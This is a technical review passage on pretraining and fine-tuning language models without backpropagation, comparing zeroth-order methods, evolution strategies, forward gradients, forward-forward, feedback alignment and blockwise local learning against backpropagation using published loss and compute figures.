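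In general, a training method that uses only loss values needs more steps as the number of parameters, d, grows. *Optimal rates for zero-order convex optimization* (Duchi, Jordan and colleagues, 2013) analyzes an algorithm that sees two loss values for each random sample of data. It needs on the order of d/ε² steps to bring the error down to ε, while an algorithm that sees gradients needs on the order of 1/ε². The paper proves that no method using only loss values can improve on d/ε² by more than a constant or logarithmic factor across all convex problems.

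Testing more directions at once shortens the run without reducing the total work. With m evaluations per step, the number of steps falls to about d/(mε²), so the total number of evaluations stays the same. Once m reaches about d, the algorithm needs about as many steps as one with exact gradients. An operator with enough chips could therefore finish quickly, but would still have to run the same number of forward passes.

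Using the same data for both losses is important. With only one loss per sample, the algorithm cannot separate the effect of the perturbation from the effect of the data, and for some convex problems the number of steps rises to d²/ε².

Changing how the random directions are drawn does not remove the factor d. *Revisiting Zeroth-Order Optimization* (Ma and Huang, 2025) shows that the smallest possible relative squared error is d − 1 among all distributions whose estimates are correct on average. Directions with entries of 1 or −1 achieve this minimum, while normally distributed entries give d + 1. The paper also proposes directions aligned with a rough estimate of the gradient, which improve accuracy for the gradient's largest components. Those components may be the ones that matter most, but the minimum total error is still d − 1.

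These lower bounds apply to the hardest problems in a class. Duchi and colleagues' proof uses linear losses in which any of the d weights could matter, and the algorithm has no advance information about which ones do. Further training a neural network that has already learned a great deal might be much easier.

### Effective dimension

Malladi and colleagues derived the same d-fold slowdown for MeZO when they made no special assumptions, but their experiments did not show it. On a model with 13 billion weights, they ran MeZO for 20,000 steps and ordinary fine-tuning for 625. MeZO came within 1% of ordinary fine-tuning's accuracy or exceeded it on 7 of 11 tasks. It used 32 times as many steps, while the worst case would be billions of times as many.

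They explain this by the curvature of the loss. A random error in the update does harm only if the loss curves upward in that direction. In a flat direction, the weights can move a long way without making the model worse. The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, describes this curvature, and its eigenvalues give the curvature along a set of perpendicular directions. The effective rank r is the sum of the eigenvalues divided by the largest one:

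r = tr(H)/‖H‖

The effective rank, r, equals d if the loss curves equally in all d directions, and 100 if it curves equally in 100 directions and is flat in the rest. Malladi and colleagues proved that, when the effective rank is low, the slowdown compared with ordinary gradient descent is of the order of r/N instead of d/N, so the result no longer depends on the number of weights.

Nearly flat directions can still raise r if there are enough of them. Suppose 100 of a billion directions have a curvature of 1 and the rest have a curvature of one ten-millionth. The rest add about 100 to the sum, so r is about 200. If their curvature is one hundred-thousandth, r is about 10,100. The amount of computation therefore depends on the nearly flat directions as well as the few sharply curved ones.

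The proof also requires the limit on curvature to hold throughout a region around the current weights, and the size of this region grows with d. Malladi and colleagues also assume that the model has already trained for many steps on the fine-tuning objective. They justify this on the grounds that their prompts make the new task resemble pretraining, and in their preliminary tests MeZO worked only with such prompts. They need further assumptions about the shape of the loss and the noise in the data to show that the time needed to reach a good solution doesn't depend on d.

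Other theoretical papers vary these conditions. *Elucidating Subspace Perturbation in Zeroth-Order Optimization* (2025) requires the condition only in a smaller region. *Zeroth-order Optimization with Weak Dimension Dependency* (2023) defines an effective dimension by summing powers of the Hessian's singular values at the point where that sum is largest. In *Learning Dynamics of Zeroth-Order Optimization* (2026), the bound is independent of the dimension only if the effective rank does not grow with the model.

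It is hard to check whether the effective rank grows with the size of the model, because computing it for a large language model takes an enormous amount of computation. Malladi and colleagues relied on indirect evidence instead of measuring it. Earlier studies had found that most Hessian eigenvalues of trained networks lie near zero, and that fine-tuning a language model can succeed within fewer than 200 dimensions. Their own experiments added further support, because training only a small set of added weights was not substantially faster than training the whole model, as it should have been if the number of trained weights determined the speed.

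### Why fine-tuning benefits more

A low effective rank makes errors in the estimate less harmful, but the estimate is no more accurate, as the cosine is just as small. *The Evolution Strategies Paradox* (Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2026) separates the useful and useless parts of each update. If the step size is α and the score is locally linear, an update moves the weights an average of α along the gradient and about α√((d − 1)/N) at right angles to it. For a model with d = 7 billion weights and a population of N = 30, the second distance is about 15,000 times the first.

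Such an update can still improve the model. Dailey and colleagues calculate that the useless movement lowers the expected gain by α²tr(Q)/2N, where tr(Q) is the total downward curvature of the score. Once the population N is large enough that this loss is small, adding more members brings no further gain. When they fine-tuned a 7-billion-weight model on small Sudoku puzzles, the improvement per update levelled off at a population of about 30.

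During much of that training, every perturbed copy scored worse than the unperturbed model, but the updates kept improving the model. In a space with billions of dimensions, random perturbations all have nearly the same length, so curvature lowers every copy's score by about the same amount. The remaining differences between the scores still reflect the slope.

Other fine-tuning experiments contradict the idea that the population must grow with the model. In *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026), a model with half a billion weights got worse late in training with populations of 8 and 16 but kept improving with 32 and 64. For models three and six times as large, a population of 16 did nearly as well as 64. In *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026), Cho and Han improved models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights using a population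 of only two. They attribute earlier failures with small populations largely to how implementations rescale the scores, though they do not conclude that a population of two is always enough.

All these language models could already do something useful before fine-tuning began. A model at the start of pretraining has random weights, so the assumption that it has already trained on a similar objective does not hold. *Elucidating Subspace Perturbation in Zeroth-Order Optimization* notes that the evidence for a low effective rank is also stronger for fine-tuning than for pretraining. Fine-tuning can also be restricted to a small set of adapter weights, while pretraining has to change all the weights.

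Ma and colleagues' forward-only pretraining run soon stopped improving, which they attribute to poor alignment with the gradient. That explanation is incomplete, because Dailey and colleagues' fine-tuning updates were almost as badly aligned and still worked. A more likely explanation is that the same errors do more damage in pretraining, where more directions matter. Nobody has shown this directly by measuring the effective rank of a large model throughout pretraining. A small population can sometimes learn from a random start, however. Dailey and colleagues trained an image classifier with 60,000 weights from scratch using only 16 members.

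### Noise from the data

Backpropagation doesn't give a perfect direction either, because it computes the exact gradient for only one batch of the training data, and another batch would give a different gradient. Estimating one batch's gradient very precisely therefore brings little benefit. In the bound of Duchi and colleagues, the error after a fixed number of steps is proportional to √(1 + d/m), where d is the number of parameters and m is the number of directions. The error is 1.41 times the error with exact gradients when m = d, and 1.05 times when m = 10d. Going from m = d to m = 10d therefore reduces the error by about a quarter but takes ten times as much computation per step.

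If the noise from the data is much larger than the gradient itself, the variance of a forward-only estimate is roughly proportional to d divided by the product of the number of directions and the number of examples. Doubling either number halves the variance. An experiment by Chaubard and colleagues is consistent with this. They continued training the same model with three combinations that have the same product: 64 directions and 1,024 text sequences, 256 of each, and 1,024 directions and 64 sequences. After 512 updates, the average losses differed by less than 0.00006 nats per byte, a negligible amount.

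An operator can thus give each member of a large population only a little data without wasting computation. However, the variance would still be about d times larger than that of backpropagation on the same total number of examples. Noisy data removes the need for exact gradients, but only a low effective rank can make forward-only training competitive.

### What EGGROLL's theorems leave out

Sarkar and colleagues' convergence theorem for ordinary evolution strategies has a counterpart for EGGROLL. Both theorems concern the average over an infinite population, and neither includes the number of members needed to estimate that average. They therefore don't show that larger models are easier to train with forward passes.

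A perturbation has a length of about σ√d, so the theorem's condition on σ keeps the perturbation within a region where the score is almost linear. Sarkar and colleagues give examples of cubic functions for which the expected update moves ever further from the gradient if σ shrinks more slowly than 1/√d. Their result for EGGROLL requires stricter conditions on smoothness and σ, but it holds even at rank one. Another theorem shows that, for bounded scores, the difference between the expected updates of EGGROLL and ordinary evolution strategies falls in proportion to 1/r as the rank r increases.

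These results are all consistent with Kaya and Hashemi's variance formula, in which the error for a given population size grows with the number of weights. Sarkar and colleagues themselves found that pretraining needs large populations, and they consider methods that test a single direction per update unsuitable for pretraining.

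## Has a language model been pretrained without backpropagation?

Several groups have pretrained language models with forward passes alone. The models learned something about text, but in the most direct comparisons they performed far worse than models of the same size trained with backpropagation. One forward-only model beat its backpropagation baseline, but it used about 180 times as much GPU time, and the baseline was weak.

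The experiments measure loss on text the model has not seen, in bits or nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). A loss of 1 bit per byte is equivalent to choosing between two equally likely values for the next byte, and a loss of 2 bits to choosing among four. A byte, which is one character of plain English text, has 256 possible values, so guessing evenly among them gives a loss of 8 bits, or 5.5 nats, per byte. Some models read tokens instead of bytes. Since a token usually covers several bytes, an equally good model has a higher loss per token than per byte.

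### EGGROLL's integer model

Sarkar and colleagues used EGGROLL to pretrain an unusual network called EGG, whose design takes advantage of the fact that evolution strategies need no derivatives. All its weights are 8-bit integers between −127 and 127. Most networks apply a nonlinear function between layers, but EGG has none and relies on the clipping that occurs when a sum leaves the 8-bit range. It is also recurrent, which means that it reads text one character at a time and carries a summary of the earlier text forward. With l layers of width D, it has

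513D + l(4D + 12D²)

weights. The main experiment used six layers of width 256, which gives about 4.9 million weights.

Each training step uses 16 text sequences from MiniPile, a small collection of varied text, and moves 100 characters further along each one. Every member of the population processes one sequence with its own rank-one perturbation. The two members of a mirrored pair process the same sequence, and the algorithm records only which did better. It adds up these results to get a total for each weight. A weight moves up or down by one integer only if its total is large enough. The share of weights that move falls from nearly all at the start to about 6% after 1,000 steps.

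Sarkar and colleagues tried populations from 2 to 1,048,576. With the largest, EGG reached a test loss of 3.40 bits per byte. A Transformer with the same number of layers and the same width, trained with backpropagation on 16 sequences per step, reached 3.58. A population of 2, which tests a single direction per step as MeZO does, did much worse than the larger populations with the same data.

The cosine formulas for random directions help explain the difference. For 4.9 million weights, a single random direction has an expected cosine of about 0.0004 with the gradient. The largest population, with 524,288 mirrored pairs, raises this to about 0.31. These figures are approximate for EGG because it rounds its scores and weights. Still, the model was small enough for a million perturbed copies to yield a fairly good direction.

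The reason EGG did better than backpropagation is less clear. Its lead of 0.18 bits probably comes from other differences between the two runs, because a population can at best recover the direction that improves the score on the current batch, and backpropagation computes that direction exactly for an ordinary network. The baseline was a different kind of network, trained with plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which applies the same learning rate to every weight. Developers normally train language models with Adam or a close relative, which adjusts the step size for each weight. EGG moves every selected weight by the same amount, which is closer to Adam than to plain SGD. A Transformer trained with Adam would have been a stronger baseline.

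The fixed batch of 16 sequences also put the baseline at a disadvantage, because it made the gradients noisy and left the baseline no way to use more computation. With 180 times the GPU time, an ordinary run could have processed 180 times as much text or trained a larger model. Sarkar and colleagues present their result as evidence that evolution strategies can use extra computation to reach a lower loss when data is limited. The experiment supports that claim, but it doesn't show that evolution strategies would outperform backpropagation if both had the same amount of computation and no restrictions on how to use it.

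The small batch limited the results of evolution strategies too. In further tests, a population of N needed about N/4,096 sequences per step for near-optimal results, or 256 sequences for the largest population. With only four sequences, populations of 262,144 and 1,048,576 performed almost identically. Larger batches would probably have improved both EGG's result and the baseline's.

### 180 times the GPU time, 22,000 times the arithmetic

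The 180-fold difference in GPU-hours is much smaller than the difference in the number of operations. In the largest run, 1,048,576 members share 16 sequences, so each sequence passes through the network 65,536 times. Backpropagation takes as much arithmetic per sequence as three forward passes. If the networks and the sequences are about the same size in both runs, evolution strategies need 65,536/3, or about 22,000, times as many operations per step, which is about 120 times the ratio of GPU-hours.

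The baseline probably used its GPU very inefficiently, because a network this small, with only 16 sequences per step, provides far too little parallel work for a modern GPU. A million parallel evaluations can provide enough. The baseline also used 32-bit floating-point numbers, while EGG used 8-bit integers, which Sarkar and colleagues describe as the fastest data type on Nvidia's H100.

Large commercial training runs already keep their chips busy and use faster number formats than 32-bit. Evolution strategies would therefore have less of an efficiency advantage in these runs, and the ratio of GPU-hours would be closer to the ratio of operations. So the factor of 180 is a poor guide to how much more computation evolution strategies would need at that scale.

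### A single direction with 355 million weights

Ma and colleagues tested one random direction per step on a much larger model, a Transformer with 355 million weights built like OpenAI's GPT-2. They pretrained it on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. The loss fell at first with a MeZO-style estimate but stalled near 8.5, while AdamW brought it below 3.0 in the same number of steps.

These losses are per token. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, so guessing evenly among them gives a loss of 10.8 nats. A loss of 8.5 is equivalent to guessing evenly among about 4,900 tokens, and a loss of 3.0 to guessing among about 20. The forward-only model had probably learned little more than which tokens are common.

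A forward-only step uses less computation than an AdamW step, so the comparison gave AdamW somewhat more computation. This hardly matters, because the forward-only run made almost no progress after the first few thousand steps. Ma and colleagues conclude that the gap is more than a constant slowdown, which a longer run could make up for.

However, the experiment shows only that one direction per step is too few. A model with 355 million weights would need about 38 million directions per step, with two forward passes for each, to reach the cosine of 0.31 estimated for EGG's largest population.

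Ma and colleagues responded with ZO-Curv, a method that keeps exact gradients. A training machine runs backpropagation as usual while idle inference chips run perturbed forward passes on a copy of the model. These passes give a rough estimate of how sharply the loss curves along each weight, which the training machine uses to set the size of that weight's step. Errors in the estimate can make a step too long or too short but cannot reverse its direction.

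On a model with 770 million weights, ZO-Curv took 3.9 hours to reach the loss that AdamW reached in 7.5 hours. But its standard setting requires 1,024 perturbed forward evaluations per step, so it needs many otherwise idle chips. It also still uses the backward pass, so it speeds up training with backpropagation but doesn't replace backpropagation. Ma and colleagues also tested an earlier method that mixes forward-only estimates into the exact gradient, and it did worse than AdamW alone.

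### Independent experts

Chaubard and colleagues pretrained the independent experts described earlier, which keep one another's perturbation noise out of their estimates. Each expert is a recurrent network of a type called LSTM, and the experiments took about 80,000 GPU-hours in all. Their training data was 100 billion bytes of FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. The method works as follows:

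1. Train one network briefly to provide a starting point.
2. Sort the text into clusters according to the words it contains, with one cluster for each expert.
3. Train each expert on its own cluster with SPSA, using only its own loss.
4. To predict new text, choose up to four experts whose clusters best match the beginning of the text, and average their predictions.

The experts exchange no gradients, scores or weights during training. Earlier researchers had trained separate experts in the same way with backpropagation.

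The output layer is an exception to the use of random perturbations. This layer turns the network's internal state h into a probability for each possible next byte. Its gradient is

(p − y)hᵀ

where p lists the predicted probabilities and y has a 1 for the byte that actually came next and a 0 for every other byte. The forward pass already provides all these values, so the chips can compute this gradient exactly without sending any error back through the rest of the network. It covers only 8,192 weights per expert. All the others learn from perturbed forward passes.

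The table compares models with about 8.4 million weights in total after 141 to 152 GPU-hours.

| Model | Directions per update | Updates | Test loss (nats per byte) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two independent experts | 64 | 65,000 per expert | 1.76 |
| Single network | 64 | 30,000 | 2.00 |
| Single network | 256 | 1,320 | 2.11 |
| Single network | 1,024 | 839 | 2.00 |
| Single network, EGGROLL | 524,288 pairs | 7,400 | 2.21 |

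The two experts also did best on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, with a loss of 2.07. The single networks trained with SPSA scored between 2.25 and 2.36, and EGGROLL scored 2.49.

Part of the advantage is speed, as each expert is half the size of the single network and the pair completed 2.2 times as many updates per GPU-hour. After 30,000 updates per expert, the pair's loss was 1.87, compared with 2.00 for the single network after 30,000 updates.

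To isolate the effect of separate losses, Chaubard and colleagues trained four experts twice from the same starting weights, once with each expert learning from its own loss and once with all four learning from the sum of their losses. The data, the perturbations and the amount of computation were the same. After 1,000 updates, the test loss was 0.035 nats lower with separate losses than with the summed loss. When they repeated the comparison much later in training, the difference after 10,000 updates was only 0.0003 nats. The later comparison used a much smaller learning rate, so the stage of training may not explain all of the change.

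The comparison with EGGROLL is harder to interpret because Chaubard and colleagues' version used a different type of recurrent network (a GRU) and processed 100 bytes of each sequence per update, compared with 1,024 for the others. Its higher loss could come from these choices as much as from the algorithm.

The learning rates also leave some doubt. In a separate set of short runs, Chaubard and colleagues tried several learning rates for one network and for two experts. Both worked best at the lowest rate tested, so even lower rates might have improved both. The two experts still had a lower loss than the single network in all three repetitions, by 0.04 nats on average.

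### How the same models did with backpropagation

Chaubard and colleagues also trained similar models with backpropagation. After about 100 GPU-hours, the single network had a validation loss of 1.01 nats per byte with backpropagation and 2.03 with forward passes alone. A loss of 1.01 is equivalent to choosing among 2.7 equally likely bytes, compared with 7.6 for a loss of 2.03. With two experts, the loss was 1.05 with backpropagation and 1.83 without it.

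After 50 GPU-hours, the backpropagation run had reached 1.02 and the forward-only network 2.12. The hardware and some training settings differed, so the comparison is not exact, but these differences are unlikely to explain such a large gap. Chaubard and colleagues conclude that their method has no training advantage over backpropagation on this task.

With backpropagation, splitting the model into experts raised the loss after about 100 GPU-hours from 1.01 for one network to 1.05 for two experts and 1.18 for eight. Backpropagation computes the exact gradient for each batch, so splitting has no perturbation noise to reduce, and the experts no longer learn from all the data together. Forward-only training benefited enough from lower noise to make two experts worthwhile, but with eight experts its loss was 2.02, almost as high as with a single network.

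Much longer forward-only runs came closer to backpropagation's loss but did not match it. A model with 256 experts and 8.44 million weights reached a validation loss of 1.71 after 41,900 GPU-hours, more than 800 times as much GPU time as backpropagation had needed to reach 1.02. Each expert had only about 33,000 weights and went through its share of the text about 700 times. The experts' small size, and not only the noise in their updates, may have limited the result.

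A much smaller model did slightly better with far less computation. With eight experts, 272,000 weights and 1,024 directions per update, it reached a loss of 1.69 after 1,070 GPU-hours. Backpropagation reached that loss in under 50 GPU-hours, so the forward-only run needed more than 20 times as much GPU time. The larger model had 31 times as many weights but did no better, which suggests that forward-only training made poor use of the additional weights. The two runs also used different numbers of experts and directions, so model size was not the only factor.

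### Claims for larger models

*Zeroth Order Optimization for Pretraining Language Models* (Allaire, Ghazvini Nejad and colleagues, 2025) observed that zeroth-order methods had proved useful for fine-tuning language models but that nobody had studied them for pretraining. The paper's own study used a model with 20 million weights.

In *Zeroth-order Kronecker optimization for pretraining language models*, a related group (Allaire, Le Digabel and colleagues, 2025) then trained GPT-2 Small, which has about 124 million weights, on OpenWebText. They found that the useful information in a layer's gradient is spread across many directions during pretraining. A method that searches only a low-rank part of each weight matrix could therefore miss some of it.

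Their optimizer, KronZO, builds each perturbation from two small random matrices using the Kronecker product, which multiplies each entry of one matrix by the whole of the other. For example, two 64-by-64 matrices, which contain 8,192 numbers in total, produce a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix, which contains 16.8 million. The rank of a Kronecker product is the product of the two ranks, so a single perturbation can have full rank. EGGROLL has to add many of its rank-one perturbations together to reach full rank.

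Full rank doesn't solve the problem of dimension, though, because a single perturbation still yields only one slope, however many weights it changes.

In their 2026 study of independent experts, Chaubard, Kochenderfer and Ré limited their models to about 8.4 million weights and focused on how well forward-only pretraining uses a given amount of computation. Chaubard and Kochenderfer had previously worked with a much larger single network in *Scaling Recurrent Neural Networks to a Billion Parameters with Zero-Order Optimization* (2025).

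*EA4LLM* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2025) makes the largest claim. It reports using evolution strategies to pretrain Transformers with 0.5 to 32 billion weights, with a population of 30 and 1,000 updates. The training data was at most 10,000 lines of text, each cut off at 256 tokens, for a total of no more than about 2.6 million tokens. The earlier example of an ordinary training run, for a model with 8 billion weights, used 15 trillion tokens.

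Liu and colleagues report that the loss fell steadily at every model size. For a model with 1.7 billion weights, the loss fell further when they used a larger population or tested each member on more text. They plot the loss but don't give final values, and they compare their method with backpropagation only on memory use. For models with 4 billion weights or more, their method needed less than a quarter of the memory that backpropagation did.

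A falling loss over 1,000 updates is weak evidence that the method can train such a model. Ma and colleagues' forward-only run also improved at first, but it stalled after a few thousand steps with the model still nearly useless. With 30 directions and 32 billion weights, the expected cosine between an update and the gradient is only about 0.00003. Fine-tuning can tolerate updates this inaccurate, but a model with random weights has much more to learn.

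It is also unclear whether the models started from random weights. Liu and colleagues describe their experiments as pretraining, but the algorithm in their paper takes a pretrained model's weights as input. If they ran it that way, they were training existing models further. Either way, the paper shows that the method can run on a model with 32 billion weights, but not that it produces a capable model.

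### Sizes and gaps

The table lists the experiments that compare forward-only training with backpropagation, together with the largest claimed models. The three rows for Chaubard and colleagues use the same validation text, so their losses can be compared. The other losses are comparable only within a row, because Ma and colleagues measured loss per token and Sarkar and colleagues measured it per byte on a different collection of text. The two networks in the first row have different designs, which limits the comparison even within that row.

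| Experiment | Model and data | Forward-only loss | Backpropagation loss | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarkar and colleagues | 4.9 million weights; MiniPile | 3.40 bits per byte (2.36 nats) | 3.58 bits per byte (2.48 nats), plain SGD | About 180 times the baseline's GPU-hours |
| Ma and colleagues | 355 million weights; OpenWebText | About 8.5 nats per token | Below 3.0 nats per token, AdamW | Same number of steps |
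| Chaubard and colleagues, single network | 8.3 million weights; FineWeb-Edu | 2.03 nats per byte | 1.01 nats per byte | About 100 GPU-hours each |
| Chaubard and colleagues, two experts | 8.4 million weights; FineWeb-Edu | 1.83 nats per byte | 1.05 nats per byte | 100 GPU-hours each |
| Chaubard and colleagues, eight experts | 8.6 million weights; FineWeb-Edu | 2.02 nats per byte | 1.18 nats per byte | 100 GPU-hours each |
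| Liu and colleagues | 0.5 to 32 billion weights; up to 10,000 lines of text | Falling curve, no final value | None reported | 1,000 updates, population of 30 |

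## Do forward-only and local learning rules do any better?

One local method pretrains language models far better than zeroth-order optimization does. It splits the network into two parts that learn separately, and it has trained a model with 2 billion weights almost as well as backpropagation. Each part still runs a backward pass through its own layers, so most of backpropagation's usual traces remain. Rules that remove more of the backward pass fall further behind backpropagation as models grow.

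Each layer does two multiplications in the backward pass, and most local rules replace only the one that produces the error signal. They still multiply a substitute signal by the layer's input to calculate how each weight should change.

### Forward gradients

A forward gradient replaces SPSA's estimated slope with the exact slope, computed by carrying derivatives forward through the layers. *Gradients without Backpropagation* (Baydin, Pearlmutter and colleagues, 2022) used forward gradients to train networks without a backward pass.

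The earlier model has three weights and inputs (1, 2, 3). With the direction z = (1, −1, 1), the forward pass computes both the output, 0.4, and the rate at which the output changes along z, 1 − 2 + 3 = 2. The loss changes at a rate of −1.2 per unit of output, so its slope along z is 2 × (−1.2) = −2.4. Multiplying z by this slope gives (−2.4, 2.4, −2.4), the same estimate as before.

For a layer that computes C = AB, the derivative that accompanies C is

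Ċ = ȦB + AḂ

where Ȧ is the derivative that arrived with the layer's input and Ḃ is the part of z that belongs to the layer's weights. This adds two matrix multiplications to the usual one, so a pass takes about 6 FLOP per weight per token, as much as backpropagation. SPSA takes 4. A low-rank direction like EGGROLL's would make AḂ cheap and bring the total down to about 4.

The direction is still random, so the estimate has about the same variance as SPSA's, but the slope is exact. *Position* (Liu, Lang et al., 2026) therefore treats forward gradients as a rough upper bound on what ordinary zeroth-order methods can achieve.

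That bound looks low for pretraining. In *Backpropagation-Free Trunk Training via the Split Forward Gradients*, Qin and Huang (2026) trained a language model with 16 million weights from scratch on WikiText-103. Plain forward gradients reached a perplexity of 2,885, compared with 150 for backpropagation. Perplexity is the number of equally likely tokens that would give the same loss.

Their own method computes the exact gradient for the output layer, which holds 80% of the weights, and uses forward gradients only for the rest (the trunk). At first, this gave a perplexity of 1,733, worse than the 668 reached with the trunk left at its random starting values, probably because Adam took large steps along very noisy estimates. With a much smaller learning rate for the trunk, perplexity fell to 387. The trunk was therefore learning something useful, but it had only about 3 million weights, and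 each step took 3.2 times as long as with backpropagation. The gap to backpropagation widened as the trunk grew.

In *Scaling Forward Gradient With Local Losses* (2022), Mengye Ren and colleagues perturbed the outputs of a layer instead of its weights, which are far more numerous, and gave parts of the network their own losses. Their method reached 69% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes.

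### The forward-forward algorithm

Geoffrey Hinton proposed the forward-forward algorithm in 2022. It trains every layer to distinguish correct examples from incorrect ones, such as an image with the right label and the same image with a wrong label. Each layer has a goodness score G, which in the original version is the sum of its squared outputs. The algorithm raises G for correct examples and lowers it for incorrect ones by minimizing

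−log σ(G⁺ − θ) − log σ(θ − G⁻)

where θ is a threshold and σ(u) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ) turns a number into a probability. If a layer's outputs for an incorrect example are 1 and 2, its goodness is 5. With a threshold of 4, the formula gives a probability of 0.73 that the example is correct, so the update lowers the goodness. Between layers, the algorithm rescales the outputs to a fixed length so that the next layer cannot simply reuse the previous layer's score.

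Each layer still computes a weight gradient for both the correct and the incorrect example, although no error travels between layers. Two forward passes and two weight-gradient multiplications take about 8 FLOP per weight for each pair of examples, compared with 6 for backpropagation on one example.

In *The Price of Locality*, Wu, Liu and Chen (2026) pretrained language models of five sizes on OpenWebText, with about 20 tokens per weight. They also tested local cross-entropy, in which each layer learns to predict the next token through its own small output layer. The table gives the perplexities.

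| Weights | Backpropagation | Local cross-entropy | Forward-forward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 million | 138 | 166 | 516 |
| 16 million | 68 | 84 | 313 |
| 30 million | 48 | 64 | 275 |
| 51 million | 39 | 54 | 256 |
| 124 million | 28 | 42 | 258 |

Forward-forward stopped improving at 51 million weights, even though the largest model also had more than twice as much data. Wu and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that all layers change at once, so each learns from inputs that keep shifting. The second is that deeper layers come to represent different inputs in much the same way, which leaves them little new to learn.

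Gong, Li and Abdulla (2025), in *Mono-Forward*, attribute more of the accuracy gap to the goodness score. When they let errors flow through the whole of a network with two hidden layers, while keeping Hinton's objective, accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose only from 48.6% to 50.1%. Ordinary backpropagation reached 58.4%. In a similar test by Wu and colleagues on a 12-layer network, accuracy rose from 53% with isolated layers to 79% with a single block, and backpropagation reached 86%. Depth may explain the disagreement, since isolating the layers can do little harm when there are only two. In both tests, the objective also reduced accuracy somewhat.

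Gong and colleagues' Mono-Forward method keeps the isolated layers but replaces the goodness score with local cross-entropy. A four-layer convolutional network trained this way reached 85.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 86.2% for backpropagation. The gap was wider on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, where Mono-Forward reached 63.3% and backpropagation 70.4%.

Mono-Forward still uses backward computation, despite its name. *Beyond Backpropagation* (2025) describes its weight gradient as a local "mini-backpropagation" through each layer. Mono-Forward would also add many weights to a large language model, because every layer needs a matrix that maps its outputs to the whole vocabulary. For a model 4,096 wide with 128,000 possible tokens, each matrix would have 524 million weights. With 32 layers, these matrices would contain 16.8 billion weights, about twice as many as an 8-billion-weight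 model.

An operator can also finish training one layer before starting the next. According to *Energy-Efficient Deep Learning Without Backpropagation* (2025), each optimizer step then changes only one layer and its output matrix, and the widest layer determines the memory requirement. But the chips must either store the outputs of the finished layers or recompute them. Recomputing them in a 32-layer network takes 1 + 2 + … + 32 = 528 layer computations, compared with 32 for a single forward pass.

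### Feedback alignment

Backpropagation sends errors backward through the same weights that carried the values forward. Feedback alignment sends them through fixed random matrices instead. This works to some extent because the forward weights gradually adjust to the random ones, which makes the error signals more useful. Direct feedback alignment skips the intermediate layers and sends the final error e straight to each layer:

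δₗ = (Bₗe) ⊙ σ′(aₗ)

Here Bₗ is the random matrix for layer l, σ′(aₗ) is the slope of the layer's nonlinear function, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The weight gradient is δₗ times the layer's input, as in backpropagation. All layers can compute their gradients at the same time because no layer's gradient depends on the gradient of the layer above it.

According to *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026), Bartunov and colleagues found in 2018 that plain feedback alignment worked on small images but did much worse than backpropagation on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. A 2019 method called Weight Mirror almost closed the gap by learning the feedback weights, but it still sends errors back layer by layer, so the hardware still runs a backward pass.

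*Scaling Laws Beyond Backpropagation* (Filipovich, Cappelli and colleagues, 2022) tested direct feedback alignment on language models with 57 to 509 million weights, using 30 billion tokens. The method removes one of the backward pass's two multiplications, which reduces the computation from 6 to about 4 FLOP per weight per token. But in the paper's fitted curves, ten times as much computation reduces the loss by only 9% with direct feedback alignment, compared with 15% with backpropagation.

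Filipovich and colleagues found no compute budget at which direct feedback alignment was a better choice than backpropagation, even when they assumed that the whole backward pass and the weight gradients took no compute. This assumption favored direct feedback alignment, because their version ran ordinary backpropagation inside each Transformer block to improve the results.

A newer variant of direct feedback alignment does better on images. *Nonlinear Direct Feedback Alignment for Scalable Backpropagation-Free Training* (Lin, Fan and colleagues, 2026) replaces each layer's random matrix with a small network that learns to imitate all the layers above that layer. The small network's derivatives convert the final error into a signal for the layer. On ImageNet, a small vision Transformer reached 66.3% accuracy with this method, 73.6% with backpropagation and 0.7% with plain direct feedback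 alignment. For this test, Lin and colleagues divided the network into three parts and used backpropagation within each. Dividing another network into 16 parts instead of 4 lowered its accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 55% to 50%, compared with 68% for backpropagation.

### Blocks with their own losses

Blockwise training keeps the backward pass within each block and removes it only between blocks. Each block receives the previous block's output as fixed data, and a small auxiliary head predicts the target from the block's output. Ordinary backpropagation then trains the block and its head on the loss from that prediction. The developer discards the heads after training.

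*NoProp* (Li, Teh and Pascanu, 2025) combines this with an idea from image generators. Each block receives an image and a copy of its label with random noise added, and learns to recover the clean label, so it can be trained without running the blocks before it. To classify a new image, the network starts with pure noise in place of the label, and ten blocks remove the noise in turn. NoProp reached 79.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 79.9% for backpropagation on the same kind of network, and both reached about 46% on CIFAR-100. However, that backpropagation baseline was weak. The one Lin and colleagues used, with a different network, reached 92% on CIFAR-10 and 68% on CIFAR-100.

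Language models provide stronger evidence. In *Greedy Local Learning for Language Model Pretraining*, Moon, Zaheer and colleagues (2026) trained models of about 125 and 400 million weights on 20 tokens per weight. For the larger model, backpropagation gave a loss of 2.418 nats per token. Local learning with the best auxiliary heads gave a loss 0.027 nats higher when using two blocks and 0.062 higher when using four. Each result comes from a single run, but most of the differences are well above the 0.0025 nats by which repeated runs varied.

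Smaller blocks do worse. With the simplest heads, the gap for the 125-million-weight model was 0.046 nats when it was split into two blocks and 0.132 when it was split into four. Wu and colleagues gave every layer of a similar-sized model its own local cross-entropy loss, and the gap was about 0.4 nats. The data and heads differed, so the comparison is rough. Moon and colleagues found that the first block learned to predict the next token almost as well as the whole network, while later blocks added little. Each block learned to make its own prediction instead of preparing information that later blocks could use.

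*SOLO* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reduces this problem by giving each auxiliary head a read-only copy of the final output layer from the previous step. No error on the current text passes between blocks, but each block learns to produce outputs that the final layer can use.

The SOLO experiments used models with 340 million to 2 billion weights, pretrained on 15 billion tokens. At 2 billion weights, perplexity on WikiText was 20.9 with backpropagation, 21.6 with SOLO using two blocks and 22.2 with SOLO using four. Average accuracy on six language tests was 46.1%, 45.8% and 45.3%, respectively. The relative gap in perplexity narrowed as the models grew, unlike the gap for rules that isolate every layer. SOLO's gap formed within the first 2 billion tokens and then stayed flat, but the largest model was trained on only 7.5 tokens per weight, so it is less certain that the gap would stay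 small in a longer run.

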